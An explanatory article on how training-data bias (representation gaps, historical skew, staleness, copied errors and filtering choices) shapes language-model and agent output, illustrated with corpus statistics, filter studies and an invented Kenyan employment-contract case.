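# Training-data bias in AI agents: how historical, regional and socioeconomic skews carry into model behaviour

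## What training data is, and four ways it can mislead a model

Training-data bias is the tendency of an AI system to reproduce the slants, gaps and outdated information in the material it learned from. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text, much of it from the web. That text covers some countries and people far more fully than others, carries its writers' attitudes, includes old rules alongside new ones, and stops at a fixed date. Models now draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, so a slant in the text can end up in a signed document or a running program.

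### From text to model to agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text as input and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which start out random and are adjusted during training.

A model learns from a body of text called a *corpus*. One large source is Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose archive of web pages goes back to 2008. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, put the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes, or 9.5 million gigabytes. That is still a small part of the web, and Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the common belief that it holds everything is "absolutely not true". Developers then filter the text they gather, which changes the mix again.

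In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next word of a passage. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this across the corpus. The penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is zero if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

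Suppose a corpus completes the sentence "The minimum wage for a cleaner in Nairobi is" ninety times with an old figure and ten times with the current one (the numbers are invented). If the model gives the old figure probability p and the current one 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. The best-trained model therefore gives each figure a probability equal to its share of the text, whether or not that figure is current or true. Real models can do better when the surrounding words help, for instance when the sentence includes a date.

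Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample answers, human ratings of its output, and rewards for results such as solving a problem correctly. The International AI Safety Report finds that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*.

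The *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered the corpus. The model's knowledge of a given subject may stop earlier, at what researchers call the *effective cutoff*. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the corpus has little text about the last months before the training cutoff. Using the model does not normally change its parameters, but the input can supply new information. In *retrieval*, software fetches documents while the model is answering and adds them to its input. These documents may contradict the information stored in the parameters.

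An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a task and writes a request, such as to search the web or save a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and so on until the task is done. A wrong word from the model can therefore end up in a search query, a spreadsheet or an email, as well as in an answer.

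### Two senses of bias

In statistics, a sample is biased if it differs systematically from the population it is meant to represent. Such bias can be harmless, as when a corpus contains too little about medieval drainage. A difficulty peculiar to language models is that the population is rarely specified. A corpus might be a fair sample of all web pages but a very poor sample of current Kenyan employment law.

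The moral sense concerns unfair treatment. Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, keep the word for a computer system that "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. Both conditions have to hold. A systematic error that leads to no unfair outcome does not count, and neither does an unfair outcome that occurs once by accident. (Whether a model that accurately reflects an unequal world is biased is a separate dispute.)

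Their workshop report uses an earlier framework by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum that sorts bias by its source. *Preexisting bias* comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that usually predate the system. Friedman and colleagues give the example of software designers who unknowingly design programs better suited to males. *Technical bias* comes from design decisions and the limits of the tools. Their example is the computerised punch card in American elections, whose layout and long written directions led less educated voters to spoil more ballots. *Emergent bias* appears only in use, typically some time after the design is finished, because knowledge, users or values have changed. For example, American educational software that rewards competition puts pupils from cooperative cultures at a disadvantage, though it may have suited the pupils its designers had in mind.

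All three kinds of bias carry over to language models. Prejudice in web pages is a preexisting bias, and a clumsy filter introduces a technical one. A model that gives the correct minimum wage at release but the wrong one after the next wage order has developed an emergent fault, though its parameters haven't changed. Because minimum wages mostly go up, the outdated figure is usually too low. The error therefore repeatedly costs employees money, which can make it a bias in the moral sense.

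*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019; final version 2021) offers a finer classification. The final version lists seven points in the making and use of a system at which harm can enter. Two of them matter most here. *Historical bias* arises when the world the data describe leads the model to harmful output, even if the data are perfectly measured and sampled. Suresh and Guttag cite work on word embeddings, an older technique that represents words as lists of numbers. In that work, "nurse" sat close to words for women and "engineer" to words for men, and embeddings built from one decade's text carried that decade's prejudices.

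*Representation bias* occurs when the training sample under-represents part of the population and the model then performs badly for some of the people who use it. This can happen in three ways. First, the developers may sample a different population from the one the model will serve. For example, data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and data from Boston thirty years ago will probably not represent Boston today. Second, the developers may choose the right population, but it may include a small group. If pregnant people are 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, even a perfect sample gives the model less data about them. Third, the sampling may be uneven, as when records of an infection exist only for patients ill enough to need further screening. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to places with a diagram in which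 a model is trained on data from three regions and used in a fourth.

Separating the causes of bias matters because models that fail in similar ways can need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a medical researcher's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and it improves. In the second, her colleague's model for hiring laboratory technicians rates women as less suitable than men. He also adds many more women to his data, but the results don't change. Her data had too few women, whereas his used biased human ratings as a measure of ability, so adding more of the same data repeated the bias.

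### Four faults, and invention

These classifications sort harms to people. To trace a wrong sentence back to the text behind it, four narrower faults are more useful.

A *representation gap* is thin coverage of a place, group, language or subject in the corpus. The correct statement is missing, or so rare that the model barely learns it. The model must still produce a next word, and it may draw on text about something similar that is better covered, such as by giving a British rule in reply to a question about Kenya.

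With *historical skew*, the training data contains the correct statement, but outdated material outweighs it. Kenya's Employment Act of 2007 allowed only employees with at least thirteen months' continuous service to complain of unfair termination. The High Court held that rule unconstitutional in 2012, and the Court of Appeal agreed in February 2025, according to Kenya Law's text of *Gogni Rajope Construction Company Limited & another v Omondi* (2025). An online copy of the statute, Sheriaplex's *Section 45 of Employment Act CAP 226*, still prints the rule, and older guides and contract templates presumably do too. Historical skew comes from outdated records, whereas Suresh and Guttag's historical bias can arise even when the record is accurate, because the problem lies in the world it describes.

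*Staleness* is error about something that changed after the training cutoff. On 26 November 2026, Kenya's president signed a law that requires employers to provide lactation rooms and reasonable breastfeeding breaks, according to allAfrica's news report *Kenya* (2026). A corpus that closed in October might well contain the 2024 bill, but it cannot contain any report of the signing.

The last fault is *plain error copied from the text*. The best-documented example is the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced to two papers from the 1950s. Digitisation had run two columns together and joined "vegetative" from one to "electron" from the other. A second accident came from Farsi, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and the phrase turned up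 in English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By comparing what outsiders know of each model's training data, they inferred that Common Crawl was the most likely source. They had to infer this because developers such as OpenAI do not disclose exactly what they train on.

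Official documents have such errors too. The Court of Appeal's judgment quotes the thirteen-month rule correctly in one paragraph but omits the word "not" seven paragraphs later, so it seems to give the right to complain to employees with *less* than thirteen months' service. The copy of Kenya Gazette's *The Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026* (2026) hosted by the accounting firm Grant Thornton lists a city cook's minimum wage as KSh 936.88 (Kenyan shillings) a day but KSh 1,754.68 an hour.

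All four faults differ from *invention*, which researchers usually call hallucination, where a model makes a false statement that no text in the corpus supports. Invention is hardest to distinguish from the representation gap, because models are apt to invent where the corpus has gaps. In principle, a search of the corpus would show whether a false statement was invented.

| Cause of the wrong statement | Was it ever true? | Does the corpus contain it? | Does the corpus contain the right one? |
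|---|---|---|---|
| Representation gap | Often, of some other place or group | Often, about that other place or group | Hardly or not at all |
| Historical skew | Yes | Yes, in many copies | Yes, with less weight |
| Staleness | Yes | Usually | No, the change came after the cutoff |
| Plain error copied | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Invention | No | No | Perhaps |

### A contract for a cleaner

This case is invented, but the law in it is real. The owner of a small café in Nakuru, Kenya, asks an agent to draft an employment contract for a new cleaner on monthly pay and email it to them. The draft gets three terms wrong. It sets basic pay at KSh 16,113.75 a month, lets either side end the contract on seven days' notice, and says that the employee may not complain of unfair termination during the first thirteen months.

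The draft's wage was the legal minimum until recently, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage Increased in Kenya from 01 May 2026* (2026). The order in the Kenya Gazette now sets the minimum for a cleaner in Nakuru and four other cities at KSh 18,047.40 a month before housing allowance, so the cleaner would lose KSh 1,933.65 every month under the draft. Section 35 of the statute, in Sheriaplex's *Employment Act CAP 226*, requires twenty-eight days' notice where pay is monthly. The courts rejected the thirteen-month bar. In the 2025 case, an engineer who had worked for about six months kept an award that included KSh 800,000 for unfair termination because his employer, despite having valid reasons to dismiss him, had not followed a fair procedure. The Court of Appeal remarked that the employment court had not fully reached consensus on the rule, which is a reason for caution but hardly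 justifies putting the rule in a contract.

Each mistake seems to have its own cause. The wage error looks like staleness, because the order was published on 29 May 2026 and applies retroactively from 1 May, so even a corpus that closed in mid-May could not have included it. The notice period error looks like a representation gap, with the model using the period from a better-documented country. The error in the dismissal clause looks like historical skew.

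But the draft alone is not enough to establish any of this. If the model's cutoff fell in August 2026, its corpus could have included the new wage order alongside many more pages giving the old figure, and the same KSh 16,113.75 would then be a case of historical skew. The seven days might be an error copied from a faulty template on a Kenyan website, or it might have no source in the training data. If the café had been hiring a cook by the hour, a rate of KSh 1,754.68 would look invented, but it would be an accurate copy of the Gazette's text.

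Evidence from outside the draft, such as dates, can narrow down the possible explanations. The High Court rejected the thirteen-month rule in 2012, before any present-day language model existed, so stale data alone is a poor explanation for that clause. Another test is to run the same request on models trained on different corpora, as Snoswell and colleagues did with their nonsense phrase. The most direct check is to search the corpus itself, but hardly anyone except the developer can do that.

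The fix depends on the answer. If the wage is out of date, retrieving the current order should correct it. Retrieval is much less likely to fix the dismissal clause, because a search for the statute may well return a page that still prints the old rule. The agent would also need the judgment, or a lawyer's summary such as CMS's *Court of Appeal declares Section 45(3) of the Employment Act, 2007 Unconstitutional* (2025). Even for the wage, the search has to find the right page. An undated article from the Kenyan outlet Business Today attributes to the "latest" wage order a range for cleaners and similar workers that tops out at KSh 15,201.65, which is even lower than the figure in the draft. If the problem is a gap in coverage, the model needs more Kenyan text, either in its training corpus or in its context. A copied error needs to be corrected at the source, but copies elsewhere will remain.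 Filtering out the phrase is not a clean solution either, because, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, a filter that removed every page containing "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove their own article explaining that it is a mistake.

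## Who and what the training text leaves out

Suppose a labour adviser in Nakuru writes a web page in Swahili explaining the new minimum wage to cleaners. Before a model can learn from it, the page has to get online, a crawler (a program that copies web pages) has to find it and be allowed to copy it, and the page has to pass a series of automatic filters. Text drops out at each step, and some places and people lose far more of it than others.

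### Who writes, and what the crawler finds

People who can't afford to use the web can't write for it. In low-income countries, a mobile package with five gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), a World Bank paper on who uses AI. The paper also cites an estimate that in 2023 fewer than 5% of people in those countries used basic digital services such as email and web search.

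Outsiders can fill some of the gap by writing about places whose residents are offline, but they do so unevenly. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which even Wikipedia and the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap were biased towards urban, affluent and English-speaking regions.

A crawler starts from a list of addresses and follows links. Common Crawl gives priority to domains that many other sites link to, and Baack pointed out that this makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. When it asked for outside help, Common Crawl wrote that its data "has always been biased towards English content". It reports that 67 volunteers added more than 4,700 addresses in other languages to the starting list between October 2024 and September 2025. That is very few for an archive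 of this size, though each address can lead the crawler to many more pages.

A site's owner can post a small file, robots.txt, that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. Baack named Facebook and the *New York Times* among a growing number of important sites that block Common Crawl from most or all of their content. These blocks could shift the archive's regional balance either way, and losing a large American newspaper makes it slightly less American. But that loss also removes edited reporting with publication dates, from which a model could learn that a rule has changed. A site missing from Common Crawl may still be in a model's corpus, because developers also run their own crawlers and buy licences.

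The endings of web addresses roughly indicate where the pages collected by Common Crawl come from. In 2026, European endings such as .de and .pl made up 29.70% of the total, Asian ones 8.89%, South American ones 2.97% and African ones 0.61%, up from 0.03% in 2009. Another 44.95% ended in .com or .net, which sites anywhere can use. North American endings account for only 1.59%, so this method reveals little about a continent whose sites mostly use .com. Still, African sites would have to favour .com far more than European ones do to explain the gap of almost fifty to one between European and African endings.

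### Languages by page and by speaker

Language is easier to measure than place. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists 30 languages with their share of the pages in an early 2026 crawl and their number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column below is the share divided by the number of speakers.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Share per 100 million speakers |
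|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | at most 2.7 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 4.6 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.83 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 11.5 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 6.5 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

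English has by far the largest share of the archive, but much less text per speaker than Czech or Basque. Tamil and Basque have the same share, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English has 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers, while Chinese has 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers, and Arabic has 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers.

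The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, links this pattern to income. Researchers call a language "high-resourced" if it has plenty of digitised text, so Catalan, Finnish and Swedish qualify while Hausa, Swahili and Zulu, with far more speakers, do not. The shortfall affects even those languages of low- and middle-income countries that have hundreds of millions of speakers, according to the World Bank's short analysis *How well does AI speak your language?*, from the same month. Dialects do even worse, because the web has less text in them than in the standard language.

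The World Bank argues that English text over-represents the populations, diseases and customs of the people and institutions that produce it. A Nigerian team building even an English-language tool for Nigerians would therefore start from text that is mostly about other places.

These figures are approximate, despite their decimal places. Common Crawl explains that the language-detection program behind them recognises 160 languages, examines only ordinary web pages, and counts each page under its main language. People in Africa alone speak more than 2,000 languages, so the program has no label for most of them. Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. A language's share also depends on whether pages, sites or words are counted. In July 2026 English had 40.58% of the pages in Common Crawl but about 49.6% of websites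 in a survey by the company W3Techs, both quoted in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026).

People whose language makes up little of the training text may still be represented in it through another language. Tagalog's share is tiny partly because Filipinos write so much of their web content in English. But when a language has few pages, a handful of publishers can supply a large part of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media account for 7.0% of the Hausa pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus.

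### What the filters remove

Developers rarely train on a raw crawl, which is full of spam, menus and broken text. One early filter sorts pages by language. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, used a language classifier to drop text that was not English. That filter would remove the adviser's Swahili page. A multilingual corpus would keep the page only if the classifier labelled it correctly. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers are unreliable on many small languages and minority dialects, so cleaning tends to remove text in them. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set built with language communities, lets developers check such classifiers on web text in 109 languages.

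Another program removes duplicates, which could reduce historical skew. If the ninety pages with the old Nairobi wage in the earlier example were reprints of one article, removing copies would leave one old page and up to ten current ones. But it could also make the skew worse, because an updated page may differ from the old one by a single figure, and a program that looks for near-duplicates might keep the old version and discard the new one.

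*Blocklists* remove text that contains forbidden words. The best known is a list of mostly sexual terms, hosted by the picture agency Shutterstock. When Google researchers made the corpus C4 from Common Crawl, they removed every page that contained a listed word, whatever the context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2021 study of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, which found that such lists also suppress non-pornographic text by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, and harmless mentions of body parts and identities.

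Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, later measured whose mentions are lost when training text is filtered. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 web crawl. They used software to find the people named in the documents, then looked up each person's gender and origin in databases derived from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikidata. They classed people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans as "post-colonial". They then ran seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed. Results for four of the filters are below.

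| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list removed women's mentions at nearly twice the rate of men's, but it removed so little in total that the balance of the corpus barely changed. Women received 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and, on these figures, 21.2% after it. The imbalance already in the web text was far larger than what the list added. The result is limited because the study covers only people prominent enough to have a database entry, and because it removed single sentences, whereas C4's makers deleted whole pages, which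 would remove more text.

Across the word lists and toxicity classifiers, pornographic actors lost more mentions than any other occupation among Western women. A second word list, aimed at slurs, had "slave" and "married to" among its five most frequent matches, so it could flag a history of the slave trade or a wedding notice.

In 2026 Stranisci and colleagues extended the work from named people to any mention of a gender or a nationality. They collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, and checked which filters had flagged each one. C4's sexual word list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5% for cisgender people (those who are not transgender), and 61.4% for women against 47.3% for men. These percentages measure how often the word list was among the filters that flagged a sentence. They are not removal rates, because the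 sample excludes sentences that passed every filter. For mentions of Central Americans the figure was 99.3%, while two classifiers that score whole sentences flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. This large gap suggests that the list was matching stray words, perhaps on a narrow set of pages.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the share for typical flagged text may be lower.

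### How a quality filter learns what good writing is

A *quality filter* removes far more than a blocklist does. The developer picks a collection of text that counts as good, often Wikipedia or OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up at least three times). A classifier learns to distinguish this collection from random web pages, and the developer discards pages that differ too much from it. OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-3 this way. "Quality" here means resemblance to text that Wikipedia editors and Reddit users like, and an adviser's plain notice to cleaners might not resemble that text much.

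Gururangan and colleagues tested such a filter on school newspapers in 2022. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* summarises their finding that filters trained on those two sources tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The survey also cites a 2024 study by Lucy and colleagues, who used web authors' descriptions of themselves to see whose pages English-language filters keep. It concludes from their work that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics.

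In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, however, the two quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women, the reverse of what the word lists did. After the Reddit-based filter, which cut more than 40% of all mentions, women's share rose from 21.5% to about 25%, and the share of post-colonial people hardly changed. The studies need not conflict, because the wealth of the place where someone writes is separate from the gender or origin of the people mentioned. A filter can discard a poor district's newspaper and keep a Wikipedia-like article about that district by someone else.

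Quality filters were poor at removing abuse. The Reddit-based filter cut about 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters had marked as harmful, so developers cannot justify the lost text on safety grounds.

### What filtering buys

The main objection to treating filtering as a fault is that it makes models better on average. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, filtered Romanian text by features such as educational value, and the models they trained on it did better on several benchmarks. Strict filtering also helped in German, which has less text to spare than English. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that models trained for several passes over a small, strictly filtered German set beat models trained for one pass over a larger, more loosely filtered one, and they were still improving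 after seven passes. But German makes up about 6% of Common Crawl's pages, and the study did not test languages with a thousandth of that share.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how strict quality filters should be. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that most of the benefit comes from removing bad text in bulk, and advises against training on a tiny "golden" subset because small high-quality sets lack diversity. If so, a developer could loosen the filter considerably and keep most of the gain. *The Common Pile* did roughly this, setting an extremely low threshold for its quality classifier.

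An average score can also rise while scores for some groups fall. Suppose 95% of a benchmark's questions concern well-covered places and 5% concern the rest (invented numbers). A filter that adds two points on the first group and subtracts twenty on the second still raises the average, by 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 points. *FineVision* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained on captioned images. When Pouget and colleagues (2024) kept only images with English captions, scores on Western-centred benchmarks rose, but cultural understanding and performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups got worse. The trade-off is less well documented for text. The German and Romanian results show that filtering improves performance on what the benchmarks test, but not which groups do worse as a result.

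### Auditing a corpus from outside

These filter studies all relied on public crawls and published filters, but commercial developers reveal much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that disclosure had declined. They list GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports did not mention how their makers filtered harmful text. Without that information, outsiders have to infer the filtering from the model's behaviour.

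One method uses *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average pretraining penalty per token, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Text similar to the training corpus should have low perplexity.

*Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) measured the perplexity of six language models on English tweets from the areas around 927 airports in about 130 countries. The models came from two open families, Facebook's OPT and the BigScience project's BLOOM. People in different places tweet about different things, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers built each sample from one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "money" and "school". This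 gave 86,186 samples of about 3,900 words each.

American and British tweets fitted the models best, and those from South and Southeast Asia fitted worst. The pattern was much the same in larger and smaller models. Results were also largely similar across the two model families, except for the smallest BLOOM model, even though the families were trained on different data. Wealth, geography and social factors did not fully explain the regional differences. Some results were odd, such as tweets from Argentina and Mongolia fitting better than those from Australia. Country averages also hid local differences, which were far larger between Indian cities than between British ones.

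High perplexity on Indian tweets suggests that the corpus contained little Indian English, but does not prove it. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that the model may lack the local grammar and vocabulary, or only the local names. Tweets that mix in Hindi words would also have high perplexity, however much Indian English the corpus contained. The models are old and small, with at most about three billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

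The other method needs only the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of frequent words and word fragments. Developers compile this list before training, and a program called a *tokenizer* uses it to cut text into tokens. If a city's name is on the list as a whole word, it was probably common in the text. Decoupes and colleagues checked the English names of 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 people. London and Paris are in the vocabulary of Google's early model BERT, but Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, is not, so BERT's tokenizer splits it into fragments. Combining this with other tests on ten models, they found that Western countries were over-represented and several African, Eastern European and Middle Eastern regions were under-represented. Models of BERT's type also tended to contain the most knowledge about the countries best covered in their vocabulary, which is some evidence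 that the measure works.

This measure is crude, though. Vocabularies range from about 29,000 to 250,000 entries across the models tested, so a city can be missing from one just because that vocabulary is small. Long names are more likely to be split than short ones. Some names are also ordinary words, so Reading and Nice would count as well-covered cities in almost any English corpus. A developer may also build the tokenizer from a different sample of text than the one used to train the model, and the vocabulary then reflects that sample rather than the training text.

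## How rarity in the text becomes error in the answer

If the adviser's page about cleaners' wages gets past the crawler and the filters, it is one page among billions and may appear only once in training. Whether the model can then answer with the page's figure depends on how many other pages give the same figure, how many give a different one, and the language of the question.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

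Training on a document that states a fact adjusts the model's parameters so that it is slightly more likely to state that fact, and training on text about other things can make it less likely again. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how the number of such documents affects answers. For a trivia question such as where the poet Dante was born, the researchers used software to search the training corpus for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the corpus held around ten matching documents, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000.

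Accuracy rises about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in matching documents, so it grows roughly with the logarithm of the count. Going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, though the second step takes a hundred times as many new documents. The counts are rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

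Human annotators who had the relevant passage in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that rare facts are not simply harder. To test the effect of document count directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model on the C4 corpus, picked 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every matching document (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did significantly worse on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both models did badly on questions that originally had few.

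Adding more web text of the same kind may not help much, because different corpora cover the same things. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by document count in each of five corpora, including C4 and Wikipedia, and correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

Later tests found the same relation. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the accuracy of a small open model more than doubled between questions whose answer appeared in one to five training documents and those whose answer appeared in more than fifty. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the works existed and were relevant. For 16 of the models, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

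quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model with 70 billion parameters would score about 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on a topic with a hundred. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. It covers only English references, and S stands in for the training text, which the researchers couldn't see.

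When recall failed, the models often substituted common material. One small model, Qwen3 8B, supplied an author called Smith for all 24 topics. Another, Llama 3.2 1B, gave nine references on political science, eight of them the same book with different years.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned them from the text has to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often a base model must get such facts wrong. The result extends a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

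The proof uses a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then the chance that the next statement from the same source concerns someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus is also about 20%. For those people, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing right. If it gives dates as often as its training text does, it will guess for them too, and nearly all of those guesses will be wrong.

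The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the share of statements whose subject appears once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of statements, and δ measures miscalibration, explained below. For the birthdays, s is 0.20, E is 364 and N is 100 million. The two middle terms come to 0.005 and 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, less δ. With a million statements this minimum falls to 7.7%, and with ten thousand the correction is so large that the formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated method exists with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the 100-million-statement example. The share of facts seen once is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

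*Calibration* here means that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, at least on average. δ measures the mismatch by taking all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/E and comparing their share of the model's output with their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong, but its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that such errors are inevitable only for base models, and that post-training could remove them. But most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

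The theorem also assumes that the corpus contains no false statements, that questions come in the same proportions as in the corpus, and that each question has one correct answer, independent of all the others. Errors in the corpus would normally make the model's answers worse. If the correct answers are related, the model can do better, because one that has learned the Kenyan minimum wage for a gardener can estimate the wage for a cleaner. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, revised the theory to allow some unseen statements to be more plausible than others. They then trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, varying the share of facts that appeared once, and found that a larger share led to more correct discoveries. This result is a reason to keep one-off facts in a corpus.

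The bound helps explain why errors cluster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the corpus's statements about American senators' birthdays are the only one about that senator's birthday, and that the figure for Kenyan county officials is 60%. A base model calibrated on each group will be wrong at least about 5% of the time for the senators and 60% for the officials, even if every sentence in the corpus is true.

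### How a majority becomes the only answer

*Decoding* turns a model's probabilities into text. In the earlier Nairobi wage example, a well-fitted model gave the more common answer, A, a probability of 0.9 and the other, B, a probability of 0.1. Software can draw answers at random in those proportions, so that one user in ten gets B, or always pick the most likely answer, so that every user gets A. The second method makes the output more skewed than the corpus, even though the model learned the proportions exactly.

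Most systems have a setting between these extremes, called *temperature*. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the split stays at 90 to 10. At T = 0.5 it becomes 0.81 to 0.01, or about 98.8% to 1.2%. As T approaches zero, B disappears. (For simplicity this treats each answer as a single token.)

Picking the likeliest answer is often sensible. If A and B are right as often as their shares suggest, always choosing A is right 90% of the time, while choosing at random in proportion to those shares is right 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Picking the likeliest answer does harm when the majority answer is wrong for a systematic reason, such as an outdated minimum wage, or when both answers are legitimate and thousands of people ask, as with requests for a story about a nurse.

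Preference training can have a similar effect. In this form of post-training, raters compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues in which raters tended to favour answers that base models gave a higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. Collecting more ratings would not remove this preference. The training usually balances the raters' approval against a penalty for moving away from the base model. If approval includes a bonus proportional to log p, where p is the base model's probability for an answer, the best balance raises each p to some power above 1. A power of 2 would turn a 90 to 10 split into 98.8 to 1.2, exactly as halving the temperature did.

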